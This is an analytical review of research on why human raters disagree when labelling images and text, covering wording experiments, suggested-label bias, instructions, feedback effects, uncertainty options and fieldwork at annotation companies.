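Studies of first impressions from faces have gone furthest in measuring how much of a judgement comes from the picture and how much from the person looking at it. In *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) fitted mixed-effects models to about 700,000 ratings of photographs of strangers for traits such as trustworthiness. They found that impressions of some traits come mostly from differences between faces, while impressions of others depend more on differences between raters. Interactions between raters and faces also accounted for a large part of the variance.

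In *Quantifying Idiosyncratic and Shared Contributions to Judgment*, Martinez, Funk and Todorov (2020) explain how to separate these interactions from noise when participants rate the same faces twice. An analyst can work out the variances from how strongly different pairs of ratings vary together, as in this invented example with a total variance of 1:

| Pair of ratings | What the two ratings share | Covariance |
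|---|---|---|
| Same face, different raters | Face | 0.30 |
| Different faces, same rater | Rater | 0.20 |
| Same face, same rater, two occasions | Face, rater and interaction | 0.75 |

The interaction is 0.75 − 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.25, and the remaining 0.25 is noise.

The share of private taste still depends on what counts as taste. If only the interaction counts, private taste's share is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.30), or 45% of the relevant stable variance. If a rater's general tendency to give high ratings also counts, the share is 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 60%. Johannes Hönekopp proposed both calculations in 2006 and found that private and shared taste contribute about equally to judgements of attractiveness.

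Findings about how people rate traits from faces don't necessarily apply to object labels. Whether an animal is a duck has a correct answer, which most people can see at a glance, but people can't tell from a photograph whether a stranger is trustworthy, and their tastes in faces differ. Trait ratings also use a scale, so people can differ in how they use the numbers, while on a yes-or-no question they can differ only in their threshold for answering yes.

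Many labels fall between naming an object, such as a duck, and judging a trait, such as whether a face looks trustworthy. "Eyeglasses" is close to an object label, and "oval face" is closer to a trait. CelebA includes "attractive" as a yes-or-no attribute, which treats a matter of taste as if it had a correct answer. Among the CATS4ML labels, "smile" requires raters to read an expression, and "coach" requires them to guess someone's job.

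The private share also shrinks as a collection includes more clear pictures. Suppose raters are perfectly consistent and, out of 100 pictures, everyone accepts 40, everyone rejects 40, and raters split evenly on the other 20. Differences between people then account for 20% of the variance overall, but all of the variance on the 20 contested pictures.

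## Experiments that change the question, the instructions or the suggestion

Two labelling projects that word their questions differently usually also differ in their raters, pay and images, and any of these differences could explain why one project collects more "yes" answers. The two CATS4ML tasks, for example, had separate groups of raters. An experiment avoids this problem by recruiting one pool of raters and randomly assigning each one to a version of the task.

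Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and these shrink as the groups grow. If raters' individual rates of answering "yes" have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is at least 12 × √(2/30), or 3.1 points, with 30 raters per version. With 300 per version, it can be as low as 1 point. Comparing two separate projects offers no such protection, because if one hired stricter raters, hiring more of the same kind would not narrow the gap.

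Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only while raters stay in the study. If long instructions make impatient people quit, the groups that finish are no longer comparable. Researchers can instead give every rater both versions in a random order, which cancels out personal habits. But a rater who has just learnt that drawings count may apply that rule to the other version.

Like a change of label, a new version of a task can change the average answer, the amount of disagreement, or both. For example, if a new wording moves one evenly split picture to 90% "yes" and another to 10%, the average stays at 50% but disagreement falls from 50% to 18%.

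### Facts and rules

A school that wants software to enforce its dress code could ask raters whether a skirt is short, or whether the outfit breaks a rule against short skirts. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether these two kinds of question get the same answer, using three sets of 2,000 images and a set of 2,000 online comments. In the factual version, raters said whether each of three features was present, and the team counted a violation if a rater marked any of them. In the rule version, other raters read the rule, said whether the image broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people judged each image in each version.

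Raters found more violations when they answered the factual questions:

| Images | Features that break the rule | Extra violations in the factual version |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| Meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs | Large; badly groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 points |

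Balagopalan and colleagues also report the average gap per image regardless of direction, which was about 10 points for clothing and 20 for meals and dogs. The clothing figure is weak evidence, because two groups of 20 raters who are evenly split over an image would differ by about 13 points on average by chance alone. The consistent direction of the gap and the tests on single images are more convincing. Those tests found a significant difference for 38% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals on which raters were divided in the factual version.

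Part of the gap could come from combining three answers. If raters wrongly mark each feature 5% of the time, an image with none of the features still has a 14% chance of counting as a violation. But raters in the rule version also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which combining answers cannot explain. A third group answered the factual questions after learning the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed from those in the rule version, so missing context doesn't explain the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

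Assignment was not strictly random. The team released the versions in successive batches on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and barred people who had done one version from doing another with the same images. The rule version took longer and paid slightly more, so it could have attracted somewhat different people. The result held after the team adjusted for age and gender, and a difference of 15 to 20 points seems too large to come from the timing of batches.

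The wording therefore changed the average answer. Its effect on disagreement depends on the share of raters who initially called a meal a violation. A 20-point drop in that share brings raters closer to agreement if it started at half, but increases disagreement if it started near 100%.

The choice of question also affected classifiers trained on the answers. When the team tested them on the rule answers, classifiers trained on factual answers were less accurate than those trained on rule answers and wrongly flagged more violations. The loss was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. The test treats the rule answers as correct, so it shows that factual labels are a poor substitute for rule judgements, not that they describe the pictures badly.

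### Confirming a label or choosing one

ImageNet's creators asked raters to confirm a proposed label. Raters saw a description of one category and a grid of candidate photographs, and ticked every photograph that contained an object from that category. They did not know what the other categories were, so a rater shown only "Norfolk terrier" may well accept any small brown terrier, even though ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds.

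In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras and colleagues repeated this task for 10,000 of the photographs, with about 14 words for each, nearly all suggested by classifiers. On nearly 40% of the photographs, raters accepted another word at least as often as the official label. Some of these photographs show several objects, but even when raters saw only one, they often accepted as many as ten words.

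New raters then saw a shortlist of words for each photograph, chose one word for each object and identified the main object. They chose far fewer words, and Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the confirmation task had caused much of the confusion.

That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The team did not randomly assign raters to the two tasks, and the second task covered only the 6,761 photographs for which another word seemed possible. The instruction to choose one word per object also guaranteed a reduction, because when nine people each choose one word for the main object, at most four words can get two or more votes. In the first task, all 14 words could get two or more votes.

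Disagreement also shows up differently in the two tasks. If nine raters all accept both "rifle" and "assault rifle" for a photograph, they agree on both image-label pairs. If they have to choose, five may pick one label and four the other. A project that only asks raters to confirm labels could therefore report high agreement on categories that raters cannot tell apart.

A better test of suggestions keeps the list of answers the same and changes only whether the question proposes one of them. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, made this comparison while relabelling objects in four well-known image collections. Raters saw an object in a box and a question such as "Is the object in the box a cup?" They could confirm the proposed class, choose a different one or press "can't solve". For a small set of objects, the team also collected answers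 without a proposed class. The table shows how much the proposal raised the share of answers that named that class, before and after a statistical correction:

| Objects | Effect of the proposal | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (street scenes) | −1.8 points | −1.5 points |
| COCO, animals | +4.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | +6.1 points | +5.5 points |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | +7.0 points | +3.2 points |
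| COCO, kitchen objects | +16.8 points | +7.2 points |

The objects were the same in both conditions, but the difference measures the effect of the proposal only if the raters were alike too. The proposed class also came first on the screen, which may have contributed to the difference. Even so, the proposal had by far its largest effect on COCO's kitchen objects, which include cups and bowls, the containers that Labov found to have no clear boundary between them.

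The tendency to keep a preset answer is called the default effect. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) also found it in several image datasets labelled with the help of proposals, and notes that some earlier research had judged it negligible. A simple model shows why both findings are possible. Suppose 10% of raters accept whatever the question proposes and the rest judge as they would have anyway. If the question proposes "cup", an object that 95% of raters would have called a cup gets 95.5%, while one that 50% would have called a cup gets 55%. The bias is therefore easier to detect on borderline objects than on clear ones.

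A proposed label can also reduce disagreement without making the image any clearer. If it raises the share of raters who call a kitchen object a "cup" by 17 points, from 60% to 77%, the chance that only one of two raters says "cup" falls from 48% to 35%. An analyst who saw only the answers given with the proposed label might conclude that the object was easier to recognise than it is.

The correction by Penquitt and colleagues more than halved the bias for kitchen objects and Pascal VOC but was much less successful at restoring the full spread of answers. For kitchen objects, it reduced the average distance between the answers with and without a proposal by only 9%. A correction can lower the share of "cup" to about the right level without recovering what the raters who accepted the proposal would otherwise have chosen.

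### Suggestions from a machine

The suggestions in that study came from earlier raters, who had marked every object that might belong to a class, and the question did not mention a source. Raters can therefore favour a suggestion without any special trust in machines. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) examined how people check answers that they believe come from AI. Its 2,784 participants in the United States looked at ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they could control which ones were wrong.

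The team randomly assigned participants to eight groups, which covered every combination of three changes:

| Change | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Participants who rejected a figure had to enter the right one | Fewer rejections, whether the figure was wrong or right |
| The first three figures were all wrong instead of all correct | No clear effect |
| The most accurate 10% of participants earned a bonus | No clear effect |

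The effort of entering required corrections made participants accept more wrong figures but reject fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared after accounting for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues emphasise the wrong figures that participants accepted, but the benefit of fewer mistaken rejections was at least as large.

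Many labelling projects also require extra work from raters who disagree with the machine. In the second CATS4ML task, raters who said the machine was wrong had to choose a reason. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that this extra step makes raters less willing to contradict the machine. However, that experiment used tables of numbers instead of pictures, and the effect could be larger or smaller when raters take only a few seconds per answer.

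Participants who had expressed more negative attitudes to AI in an earlier survey were more accurate. Attitude was not randomly assigned, so something else about these people could explain the difference. The result also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Four of the last seven figures were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. If sceptics catch 10 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions but also reject 10 points more of the correct ones, their accuracy is 1.4 points higher when four suggestions in seven are wrong, but 8 points lower when only one in ten is wrong. Choosing sceptical raters would therefore be a mistake for many projects.

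Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much the suggestions changed people's answers. It also measured accuracy, not how often participants disagreed. Suggestions may influence people more when a question has no clear correct answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers' answers to a deliberately ambiguous task moved towards a language model's suggestions. It does not establish whether people with specialist knowledge would be less susceptible.

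### "The machine said no. Was it right?"

Negative predictions in the second CATS4ML task could confuse raters as well as sway them. If a rater sees a bird but loses track of the double negative and presses "yes", Parrish and colleagues record the answer as "not bird", just as they do for a rater who trusted the machine's prediction.

Deference and slips have different effects on other kinds of picture, however. The table shows the label that each would produce:

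| Picture | Machine's prediction | Careful rater | Rater who defers | Rater who slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Bird | Bird | Bird | Bird |
| Bird | Not bird | Bird | Not bird | Not bird |
| No bird | Bird | Not bird | Bird | Not bird |
| No bird | Not bird | Not bird | Not bird | Bird |

The last two rows separate the explanations. Deference moves labels towards the machine's prediction, whether it is positive or negative, while slips happen only when the prediction is negative and turn obvious non-birds into birds. An analyst with the individual CATS4ML answers could look for this pattern in pictures that raters had found easy in the first task. An experiment could also choose the prediction at random and give half the raters the buttons "Bird" and "Not bird", which would keep the suggestion but remove the double negative.

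Neither Beck and colleagues nor Penquitt and colleagues used negative suggestions, so slips of this kind cannot explain their results. Balagopalan and colleagues came closer to testing negation. They asked some raters whether an item complied with a rule instead of whether it violated it, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that simply reversing a question does little harm. But they ran the check on only part of their data, and "Does this violate the rule?" is much easier to follow than a question about whether a machine's "no" was right.

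### Instructions and examples

Instructions may change how well raters do a task, as well as what they think the question means. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) asked 156 professional annotators from four companies and 708 people on Mechanical Turk to outline surgical instruments in video frames from bowel operations. They tested three sets of instructions. For each set, four people from each company and four from Mechanical Turk outlined each of 234 frames. In total, 60 people outlined each frame, which produced the study's 14,040 images.

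The team compared the outlines with high-quality reference outlines. It counted a severe error when an outline missed an instrument completely.

| Instructions | Slides | Words | Change in severe errors (median of five providers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 7 | 168 | – |
| Longer text | 10 | 446 | 0.4% more than with short text |
| Longer text with pictures | 16 | 961 | 34% fewer than with longer text |

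The longer text made no significant difference. The version with pictures reduced severe errors at every provider, by 14% to 52%, and helped most with difficult frames, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. The pictures did not significantly improve the accuracy of outlines among workers who found an instrument, so their main benefit was helping people recognise what to outline.

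Each worker used only one set of instructions, but assignment was not random. All the providers used the short text first, then the longer text and finally the pictures, with at least ten days between rounds. The companies chose their own staff and could have assigned better people to a later round. The version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the longer text. Pictures are still the most likely explanation, because the earlier increase from 168 to 446 words had not helped, but confirming this would require an experiment that adds only the pictures.

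The provider affected severe errors even more than the instructions did. Other things equal, the odds of a severe error were 0.09 times as high for professionals as for Mechanical Turk workers, and 0.37 times as high with the illustrated instructions as with the short text. The professionals used different software, so the gap between providers is not purely a difference between people.

*Quality Assured*, a follow-up by the same group, compared better instructions with another common remedy, having experienced staff at the companies check and correct the outlines. Checking changed the median quality score by less than 2% at any company whose staff had one of the longer sets of instructions, while better instructions improved quality much more. The design was again sequential.

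These results partly support Aroyo and Welty's objection to detailed guidelines, because adding text had no measurable benefit. They also show that guidance can improve quality as well as agreement. An instrument is either in the frame or not, so Rädsch and colleagues could measure errors against a reference. The spread of quality scores also narrowed, by a median of 58% across the providers. An example picture labelled "bird" would probably be just as effective at getting raters to agree about a drawing of a robin, but no reference could show that their new answers were more accurate.

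Examples can also influence raters through feedback during the task. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this on a commercial platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Users looked at photographs of white blood cells and identified blast cells, which can be a sign of cancer. Blast cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told users whether they had judged those correctly. Blast cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some users and in 50% for others.

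The team randomly assigned the platform's users to four groups, and 290 people did enough of the task to be counted. Users chose whether to take part, but the final groups were similar in size, from 67 to 75 people. When blast cells were rare in the feedback, users who answered yes or no, or gave a probability, missed about 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the unlabelled images. When half the feedback images showed blast cells, users missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. The unlabelled images and the definition of a blast cell had stayed the same, so the feedback had moved the users' threshold for saying "yes".

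Collecting more answers does not necessarily correct this kind of bias, because the bias pushes everyone in the same direction. Epping and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students were told how common blast cells would be. When only 10% of the images showed a blast cell, individual students missed 51% of the blast cells, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. Balanced feedback would also be a problem for labels such as "coach", because whoever decided the "known" answers would be teaching raters what the word means.

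### Sliders and "unsure" buttons

In the same experiment, two of the four groups answered yes or no, and the other two used a slider to rate how likely the image was to contain a blast cell. With mostly negative feedback, individual users missed similar numbers of blast cells with either form of answer. But when the team combined nine answers per image, the yes-or-no groups missed 28% of the blast cells and the slider groups missed far fewer.

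For example, suppose four of nine people put the chance of a blast cell at 90% and the other five put it at 45%. If they can only answer yes or no, the result is five to four against. If they use a slider, their average answer is 65%, which favours a blast cell. Only the slider shows that the five who would answer no were nearly undecided.

Probabilities also make it possible to correct a shared bias. Epping and colleagues used the formula

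ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

where p is the original probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β come from the images with known answers. If both are 1, for example, an average of 35% becomes 59%. With mostly negative feedback, correcting each user's answers and then the averages reduced the share of missed blast cells to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other images. Correcting only the individual answers made the misses worse, at around 60%. The method depends on having correct answers for some images, so it suits blast cells better than disputed uses of a word.

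An "unsure" button is a simpler way to record doubt, but there is less evidence about it. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) cites an earlier experiment in which the option improved label quality. It also notes that workers need to be paid for honest "unsure" answers, so the same budget buys fewer usable labels.

In *Millionaire*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) compared three arrangements on Mechanical Turk, in which workers had to answer every question, could skip questions, or could ask for a hint. They argue that skipping improves the labels but can leave too few of them when a task is difficult. However, each arrangement had its own payment rule, and workers who used hints earned less. Differences between the arrangements could therefore come from the pay as well as from the option to skip or ask for a hint. To isolate the effect of either option, researchers would have to randomly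 assign raters to versions with and without it, and keep the pictures, instructions and pay the same.

Such an experiment would also need to count disagreement in more than one way. Suppose four of ten raters are sure a distant speck is a bird, two are sure it is not, and four cannot tell. Without an "unsure" button, the last four guess, and if they split evenly, the result is six "yes" and four "no". With the button, the result is four "yes", two "no" and four "unsure".

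| Measure | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are "yes" | 60% | 40% |
| Share of definite answers that are "yes" | 60% | 67% |
| Pairs of raters who contradict each other | 53% | 18% |
| Pairs of raters whose answers differ in any way | 53% | 71% |

The "unsure" button could appear to raise or lower both the average answer and the disagreement, even though nobody's view of the speck has changed. Krippendorff's alpha for unordered categories would count the honest "unsure" answers as extra disagreement, although the raters now contradict each other much less often.

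## Interviews, workplace studies and raters' own comments

An experiment can show that changing the question changes raters' answers. To learn why raters chose those answers, or whether a supervisor had already told them what to answer, researchers have to interview raters, read their comments or watch them work.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of bad labels:

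| Source | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Error | The rater does not follow the instructions |
| Ambiguity | The instructions leave the answer open |
| Impossibility | The image or text lacks the necessary information |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the rater's values or beliefs |
| Identity | The wrong kind of rater answers, such as an AI in a survey of human preferences |

By these definitions, the drawing of a robin is ambiguous, while a photograph of what may be a Thanksgiving dinner is impossible to label. Raters split their votes in both cases, and a rater's comment can sometimes show which problem caused the split.

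### Comments on unsafe images

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied raters' comments on AI-generated images and their prompts, evidently from the DIVE dataset. After scoring each image's harm to themselves and to others, raters chose reasons from a list: violence, sexual content, stereotypes or hate, and other harmful content. They could also answer that they had not understood the image or that it was harmless. The comment box came at the end.

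The raters left 5,372 comments, on about one in six judgements. A third of the raters wrote none, while 90 raters commented on more than 20 images each, supplying at least 35% of the comments. The comments are therefore a good guide to the range of reasons, but not to how common each reason was.

Most raters (79%) gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and 11% did the reverse. The gap was smaller among women than among men. Wang and colleagues checked whether women's smaller gap was because many of the images sexualised women, but removing 350 sexual or gender-related pairs hardly changed the result. The women's answers may reflect general sensitivity to harm more than a reaction to pictures of their own group.

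Wang and colleagues measured agreement with CrowdTruth's unit quality score, where a higher score means more agreement. The score was 0.568 for harm to self and 0.658 for harm to others, which indicates more agreement about harm to others, but they write that raters were more consistent about harm to themselves. The scores seem more credible than the written claim, because demographic groups in DIVE also differed less when they estimated other people's reactions. People who react differently themselves may still share an idea of what the public finds offensive. However, unit quality has no correction for chance, so part of the gap could come from how raters used the scale.

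The comments are most useful where they show that raters were answering different questions. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters chose violence as a reason and four said the image was harmless. One commenter saw a man covered in blood. Another thought some people would find the image violent but pointed out that it was described as paint. These two may have the same idea of violence and disagree only about whether to take the prompt into account. Raters were told to judge the image, but many also commented on the prompt, and some called a prompt harmful and its image harmless.

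Raters also considered things that the form had no category for. Some found distorted faces or misplaced limbs disturbing, although the instructions never mentioned image quality. One rater dismissed a distorted face as harmless, while another took the distortion in a different image as a sign of pain. Others objected that the image did not match the prompt. Images that raters had marked as harmless accounted for the second-largest share of the 233 mentions of fear that Wang and colleagues counted.

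Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard categories miss important kinds of harm. The examples support this, but the word counts exaggerate the problem. Nearly half the mentions of fear concerned violent images, which the form covered, and raters could have chosen "other harmful content" for most of the rest. The counts may also include remarks such as one that an image was "not as scary as the prompt sounds".

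The evidence about moral reasoning is weaker still. The team had the language model GPT-4o sort comments by moral theme and found less agreement on images whose comments mentioned purity, a theme linked to disgust. When they tested the model on Reddit posts that people had already sorted, only 31% of the posts it assigned to purity belonged there.

Raters wrote their comments after choosing a score, so the reason a comment gives may not be what led to the score. Someone who disliked a picture could look for a respectable reason afterwards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they could not ask follow-up questions. A randomised experiment could test the reasons directly, for example by showing some raters the picture of the sleeping man with the prompt and others the picture alone.

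### Two labelling companies

The DIVE raters worked without a manager, but much image labelling takes place in companies where supervisors check every stage. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is based on several weeks spent at two such companies in 2019. The company in Buenos Aires had about 200 workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia had about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture.

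The team observed projects and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. The interviewees included managers of larger labelling companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin firm that buys labelled images. The team used grounded theory, a method in which researchers sort interviews and field notes by theme and build an explanation from the themes that recur.

In one Sofia project, annotators outlined damage in photographs of cars and graded its severity. The client supplied the instructions, example pictures and software. A project manager reviewed the work daily and called annotators into the office when their labels diverged. The company's founder valued these "alignment meetings" for standardising everyone's understanding. An analyst who received only the finished labels would not see the disagreements that prompted the meetings.

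The Buenos Aires company had a project with no predefined categories. A potential client wanted it to count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station, and the team had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own class. The quality analyst described trying to guess what the client would value most. To save time, each annotator counted one class of vehicle. There was no second count of any class to compare, so any difference in how annotators understood "van" would have gone unnoticed.

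In another Sofia project, three annotators labelled faces by sex, age band and ethnicity. The client's list of ethnicities was Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican, with no category for people from the Middle East, the annotators' own region. The annotators nevertheless called the task straightforward, and the project manager could not remember any questions about it. When the company was unsure about a label, it asked the client and accepted the answer.

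Miceli and colleagues argue that clients and managers impose their categories on annotators, and that annotators mostly come to see those categories as self-evident. They draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to make an arbitrary classification seem natural. If they are right, a rater's background may have little effect on the finished labels, because the company corrects answers that differ from the client's view.

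The fieldwork is good evidence of how companies settle disagreements, but not of how much annotators disagreed. Miceli and colleagues report no agreement scores and did not compare labels from before and after a correction. The absence of questions about faces does not necessarily mean that annotators agreed about them. Three annotators could each find a woman's age obvious and still put her in different age bands, especially since people tend to overestimate how many others share their concepts, as Martí, Wu and colleagues found. Many of the Sofia workers spoke limited English, so a short answer such as "it's easy" may leave out doubts they could not express.

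Both firms in the study by Miceli and colleagues practise impact sourcing, which means hiring people from poor or vulnerable groups. The researchers preferred companies with clear hierarchies, where they could trace decisions to particular people and expected tensions over power to be more visible. They limit their results to this kind of company. Their study can show that a practice exists, but two workplaces are too few to show how common it is.

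### Pressure to agree

Researchers who manage labelling projects feel a similar pressure. Most of those Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement because they thought other people would not accept their data without it, although several doubted that it meant the labels were correct. One team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and switched from judging single sentences to judging longer passages because this would raise agreement. As a result, a remark repeated several times in one exchange counted only once.

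Managers can also put pressure on raters through pay. According to Harvey and colleagues, *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that managers often treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions were unclear, this would give annotators a reason to guess the expected answer without making the instructions any clearer. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) describes subtler controls, such as interfaces with fixed labels and platforms that give workers no way to comment.

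*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, makes the broadest case that labelling projects suppress disagreement. The team collected 30,897 records from seven computing and AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. They narrowed these to 3,043 with a keyword filter, to 489 by screening titles and abstracts, and to 346 by reading the full texts. Three researchers then grouped the papers by theme. Only 48 of the 346 papers are mainly about computer vision, while 99 concern subjective judgements such as toxicity and hate speech.

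Munir and colleagues identify several practices that suppress disagreement:

- Projects keep the majority answer and discard the others.
- They treat high agreement as proof of quality, which encourages them to remove raters who differ.
- Workers who fear losing pay give the answer they think the client wants.
- Raters check a machine's suggestion instead of choosing a label themselves.

These claims are all plausible, and independent evidence supports some of them. In Penquitt and colleagues' experiment, a proposed label influenced raters on most sets of objects but not all. That result fits poorly with the review's claim that such suggestions "effectively remove human voices from the loop".

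High agreement scores do not always require removing dissenting raters or labels. The two CelebA annotators agreed almost perfectly about "eyeglasses" because the answer was usually obvious. Munir and colleagues cite three works for the claim that such removal is required, but one of them, Wong and colleagues' article on cross-replication reliability, proposes another agreement measure rather than abandoning such measures.

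Munir and colleagues also claim that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. That may be true of a pool made up mostly of such raters, but it could not be true in the same way of a vote among the Sofia annotators. The review's best figure on this comes from an experiment on toxic comments, in which changing the demographic make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of the decisions, a substantial effect that still left most decisions unchanged.

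Some of the citations do not seem to fit the claims either. Munir and colleagues cite three papers for the statement that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers. Judging by their titles, one is about dialogue systems for images, another is about uncertainty in discriminatory algorithms, and only the third compares paid and unpaid contributors.

The review usefully catalogues ways projects can lose disagreement between raters. It does not combine effect sizes, and the number of papers on a theme is a poor guide to how often a practice occurs or how many labels it changes. The literature is also less independent than its size suggests. Ding Wang co-wrote both the review and *Just a strange pic*, and Miceli and Yang co-wrote both the study of unpaid annotators and the fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia.

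### Background or management

The comments study also supports the view that raters' backgrounds drive disagreement. For one pair involving a racial slur, every Black rater judged the image safe and every other rater judged it unsafe. But each explanation had the most support in the setting that favoured it. The DIVE instructions asked people to draw on their "unique values" and "personal experiences", while the Sofia annotators had a client's rules and a manager who enforced them.

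The two explanations are compatible. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes companies that give annotators a fixed list of races without defining them. Annotators rely on their own experience and disagree, and the companies respond by monitoring consistency and retraining people. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) also reports that annotators' backgrounds shape their labels and that instructions carry great authority.

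Researchers could separate the two influences by recruiting people from two backgrounds at each of two companies and having everyone label the same images before and after training.

| Observation | Favours background | Favours management |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees most after training | People of the same background, even at different companies | Colleagues, even of different backgrounds |
| Gap between backgrounds after training | Stays about the same | Mostly disappears |
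| Effect of a new client's rules | Small | Large, for both backgrounds |

Suppose that before training, 80% of raters from one background and 50% from the other accept the label "coach" for a set of photographs, and that after training the figures are 70% and 68%. Background would explain much of the initial disagreement but almost none of what remained. An analyst who had only the final labels would see a two-point gap and might conclude that background had never mattered.

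None of the interview or workplace studies made this comparison or estimated how much of the variance in labels comes from raters' backgrounds, instructions or fear of losing pay. Existing records are unlikely to help, because Miceli and colleagues found that companies left most steps of the labelling process undocumented. Researchers would probably have to collect raters' first answers themselves, before any manager corrected them.
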